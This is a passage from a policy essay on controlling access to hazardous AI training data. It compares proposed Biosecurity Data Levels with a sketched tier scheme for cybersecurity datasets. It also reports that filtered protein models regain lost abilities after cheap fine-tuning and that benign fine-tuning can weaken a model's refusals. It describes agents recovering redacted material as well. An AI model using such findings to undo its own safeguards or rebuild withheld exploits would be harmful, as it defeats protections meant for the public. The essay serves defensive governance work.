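AI seems to help much more when the whole task is on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. We can't calculate a precise ratio between the two studies' results, because one measured accuracy on computer tasks and the other measured completion of laboratory work. But the results do suggest that reviewers should not treat the laboratory trial as reassurance when judging security data. Attackers also have tacit knowledge, such as a feel for which part of a network to try next,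 but they apply it by typing, and a model can learn from a record of what they typed.

The gap between the fields may also narrow, because a laboratory protocol starts to resemble a program once a machine can carry it out. Pannu and colleagues warned in 2024 that barriers of skill and equipment were falling, partly because researchers can now pay to run experiments remotely in automated laboratories. Chan and colleagues describe a robot that assembled DNA correctly from instructions written by an AI model.

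### Which safety measures still work

The United States Government's 2024 guidance listed measures that committees could include in a risk mitigation plan. It also called for a plan covering a dangerous organism from its creation to its safe destruction. The table sorts the main measures by what they could do for a text dataset.

| Measure | Use for a text dataset |
|---|---|
| Containment | Lost once a copy leaves the team; until then, an offline computer does a similar job |
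| Inventory and tracking | Mostly lost, because copying a file leaves nothing missing |
| Destruction | Lost after release, because deleting one copy leaves the others |
| Health checks for staff | None |
| Redesigning the research | Survives: the team can use patched flaws instead of unpatched ones |
| Testing countermeasures first | Survives: the team can check that a patch or filter works |
| Redaction | Survives, but people and models may fill the gaps |
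| Restricted sharing | Survives until a recipient passes the file on |
| Timing of release | Survives, especially for flaws that will soon have a patch |
| Training staff and reviewing progress | Survives almost unchanged |

Redesign is the most dependable of these safeguards because it works even if every later one fails. If a team never collects a working exploit, no one can steal it from the dataset.

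Instruction-response pairs are easy to redact. A team can delete a response or replace the crucial lines of an exploit, which the guidance describes as trying to "decouple" worrying details from useful ones. But an expert can tell from an obvious gap which detail matters, and may be able to reconstruct it from the rest of the record. The guidance sensibly tells committees to check whether a change creates new risks.

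AI makes it easier to reconstruct withheld details. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that measures how well AI agents can recreate a biological tool from limited public information. A security team could run a similar test by giving an agent the redacted dataset and access to the public internet, then counting how many of the missing exploits it recovers. If it recovers most of them, the redaction mainly inconveniences honest readers.

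These measures can also be combined. A security team could publish descriptions of attacks immediately, give a few laboratories access to the working code, and release it more broadly once a patch was widely installed. According to the guidance, such planning works better at the start of a project than at publication. The guidance also notes that restricting publication can have consequences under export-control law, so a university should check for these before sending part of a dataset abroad.

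### Biosecurity Data Levels

Biologists who worry about AI have started to treat data as a hazard separate from the laboratory. In February, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposed Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a longer account by an overlapping group, describes five tiers, each based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

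| Tier | What a model could learn | Who gets access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Everyone | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for odd behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump species, survive outdoors or escape detection | People with accredited identities | As above, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
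| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | People with an approved use | As above, plus a trusted research environment and decoy records |
| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | People who pass advance screening | As above, plus facial recognition and a record of where data came from |

Most biological data would stay in BDL-0. The higher tiers mainly cover functional data, which link a change in a virus to an effect, such as better binding to human cells. Bloomfield and colleagues think these data are especially useful for designing dangerous viruses, because a virus's behavior in the body is hard to predict from its genome alone.

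In a **trusted research environment**, approved researchers don't download the data. They send code to a secure computer that holds it. The computer has no incoming internet connection, and the operators log each job. Researchers get back only results that have passed a check, which could include a search for dangerous sequences. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study health records in a similar way. For the most hazardous data, the operators would also withhold the weights of any model trained on the data, because people can sometimes extract training data from weights.

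This arrangement gives text something like containment, but training large AI models inside such an environment would need expensive secure computing. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. They also want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would apply to all scientists, whoever funded them, which would close one of the gaps in grant-based review.

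The BDL proposal criticises the US dual-use policies as too vague for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", yet it uses the same phrase to define every tier from BDL-1 to BDL-4. It relies on the Board to translate the tiers later into exact rules naming virus families, types of data and quantities. This is a fair plan, but writing those rules is the hardest part of the work, and it has not been done.

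### Does controlling data control abilities?

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers are based on the assumption that a model's abilities stay close to the content of its training data, and they call for more testing. They cite two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, that performed worse on virus tasks after their developers left viruses out of the training data.

A larger test supports them. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a protein model with and without viral proteins. The filtered versions did worse on viral proteins, particularly those from viruses that infect humans, but mostly kept their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models.

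But fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing virus families restored the lost performance, at a computing cost of about $80 even for the largest model. The summary in AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable.

Both halves of this result support controlling data, since the $80 repair works only for someone who can get the missing sequences. They also show the proposal's largest gap, which is that the BDL rules would cover only newly created data. Scientists have already published large numbers of viral sequences, so the proposal could keep future measurements from an attacker but could not prevent a repair that uses public data.

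The content of a security dataset is a less reliable guide to its risk than the content of a laboratory protocol, since fine-tuning on even harmless maths problems can weaken a model's refusals. Review tiers based only on content would miss this effect.

### Objections and the official response

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a March 2026 blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposal but questions how it would work in an emergency. Within weeks of the first genome's release, laboratories around the world were studying how the new virus attached to human cells, and vaccine developers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020. Much of that work might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4.

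The proposal includes an exception for serious outbreaks, but a panel would have had to grant it in January, when no one knew how serious the outbreak would be. An automatic exception for any newly discovered human virus would be faster, though it would also open the data that an attacker might want most.

Security has the same problem on a shorter timescale. When attackers start using a new flaw, defenders everywhere need details that day. A security version would need to open records automatically once attacks begin, because a committee that took a week to meet would mostly be protecting information the attackers already had.

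US officials have shown more interest in supplying biological data to AI developers than in restricting it. Pannu (2025), who co-wrote the proposal, asked Congress in December 2025 to have the White House science office write a targeted framework for data controls. The Congressional Research Service's overview, updated almost a year later, covers DNA screening and several bills but does not mention BDLs. According to the overview, Congress has passed no law giving agencies broad powers over AI in biology.

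Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology promotes bills along similar lines, including one to collect and sequence the genomes of organisms on public land.

These aims can be compatible. In a memo published by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Judd (2026) argues that controlled access would make it safe to pool federal biological data. Without access tiers, the pooled data could become a single target for attackers, and records that are harmless separately might together reveal how to reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics. The Kent team's dataset raises a milder version of this concern.

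Others would control the tools as well as the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, compares BDLs with a framework from the non-profit NTI that bases access to biological AI tools on their risk. Security companies already similarly reserve their most permissive models for vetted users.

### What tiers for security data would need

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls are worthwhile partly because biological data are expensive to produce, while computing is widely available. Most security text costs little to produce, so restricting access to it would achieve less. Tiered access makes the most sense for the few security records that are scarce and took expertise to find.

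A security version could look like this. It is only a sketch, and no agency or company has adopted it.

| Tier | Typical contents | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defensive advice, standards, exploits that have been public for years | None |
| 1 | Large new collections of phishing emails or attack descriptions | Login and a record of downloads |
| 2 | New working exploits for patched flaws that many systems still have | Proof of identity and an agreed use |
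| 3 | Working exploits for publicly known flaws without a patch | Use inside a trusted research environment |
| 4 | Flaws that the software's maker and the public do not know about | Release only to people who can fix them |

These tiers would need features that the biological ones lack. They would have to cover copying a record as well as training on it. Each record would also need a review date, because an exploit in tier 3 could move to tier 2 when a patch appears and to tier 0 some years later. A collection might need a higher tier than its individual records.

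Security reviewers would have one advantage over biologists, because they can look up or test the answers to several of their questions, such as whether the code runs, whether a patch exists, and roughly how many systems have installed it. Biologists often have to guess whether a change would make a virus spread more easily.

#### A public archive of old exploits

Suppose a team wants to turn a public archive of exploits, such as the Exploit Database, into training data. If the tiers depended only on content, thousands of working exploits would go into tier 2 or higher, even though anyone can already read them on the archive's website. Making the team's users prove their identity would burden students and defenders, while an attacker could still get the exploits from the archive.

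The BDL proposal avoids this by exempting existing data, but the team's dataset is partly new. If the team only changed the format, tier 0 seems right. If it added clear instructions, repaired broken code and grouped exploits into complete attacks, it may have made the archive much more useful to a beginner. In that case, the committee should judge the additions and might put the finished dataset in tier 1 or 2.

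Much of CyberLLMInstruct would probably fall in tier 0 or 1 under these rules, though the adversarial prompts and any working code might belong in a higher tier.

#### Unpublished flaws

A collection of unpublished flaws fits the biological tiers better. The data are new, few people have them and finding the flaws took skill, so restricting access can keep them from attackers. The collection would go into tier 4.

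But secrecy alone would leave every user of the software exposed to anyone else who found the same flaw. The software's maker has to know about the flaw to write a patch, so the top tier needs a way to report flaws to the maker as well as restrictions on access. In virology, keeping a dangerous measurement secret does not usually prevent a comparable fix.

A team also probably doesn't need to train on unpublished flaws. It could train on patched flaws of the same kind and keep a few unpublished ones for testing the model in a secure environment. If it did train on unpublished flaws, it would have to restrict access to the model too, because the model might reproduce a flaw for anyone who asked.

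Some controls that work for large biological datasets would fail for cyber-security text. If a host let each user download 100 records a day, copying a dataset the size of CyberLLMInstruct would take about 550 days, and the host would have plenty of time to notice. But someone who wanted a single unpublished flaw could download it on the first day, or read it and remember it.

### Why one leak is enough

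Restricted sharing depends on every person who holds a copy. Suppose 40 laboratories have a dataset and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, through theft, carelessness or a dishonest employee. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

In one year: 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

In five years: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

With five laboratories instead of 40, the five-year figure falls to about 22%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a host should worry about the number of copies even if it trusts each recipient.

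A single leak can put a dataset beyond its owners' control, because once somebody posts the file publicly, other people can save it, translate it, mix it into larger datasets or train models on it. Removing the original then mostly affects honest users, who are the most likely to respect the removal. Nobody can patch a dataset after its release, although people can sometimes patch the flaws it describes.

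Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, whereas a laboratory may notice that a vial is missing. A thief also has to transport a biological sample and keep it alive. Biological material can still multiply, though, since a thief could grow a tiny stolen sample into a large supply, and a virus that escapes can spread without anyone's help.

Watermarks, hidden marks that differ between copies, can help a host find out who leaked a dataset and may deter careless recipients. They cannot undo a leak, and a language model could probably remove many of them by rewording the text. Decoy records can warn the host of a break-in, but by then the intruder may have taken the real records too.

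A trusted research environment keeps a dataset to one copy, so the host can still end a user's access by closing their account. But that copy becomes a more attractive target, particularly if several teams pool their most dangerous records there. The operators would need to defend it against attackers whose methods it contains.
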